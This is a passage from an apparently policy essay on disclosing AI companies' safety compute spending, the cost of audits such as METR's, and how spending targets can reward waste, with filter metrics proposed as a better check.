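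The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a broad total. A rival would learn very little about how to build a better model from safety's share of R&D compute. But figures published every two weeks could reveal when a large training run begins, because R&D compute would jump. Auditors could see the figures at once and the public a few months later. That delay would matter little for judging whether a company had kept a yearly promise, but it would be too long for enforcing a slowdown.

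Cost is a weak objection to auditing a large company. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. At the $1 million per person-year assumed earlier, that is about $500,000. A permanent team of 20 auditors would cost $20 million a year, or 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The same team would cost half the $40 million revenue of the small firm in the first example. Like model testing, an audit is largely a fixed cost, so a small firm needs a lighter one. Besides the auditors' fees, a company would have to pay its own staff to keep sorting jobs by purpose.

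Spending targets cause a more serious problem, because they reward waste. If a law had required Anthropic to spend 5% of revenue on filters, the company would have met the requirement with its 2025 filter, at an estimated 5.6%, and been penalised for the better 2026 one, at 0.3%. A lab short of a compute target in December can also rerun old experiments until it has used enough chip-hours. An auditor would find real, correctly labelled safety projects, even though the reruns taught nobody anything new.

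This is a reason not to treat spending as a measure of safety, but outsiders still need spending figures to check whether a company kept a promise to spend. A regulator could ask how many attacks a filter stopped in testing, how many harmless requests it refused, and how much it added to the cost of a query. With all three figures, the regulator could tell whether a falling safety budget came from a better filter or a weaker one.
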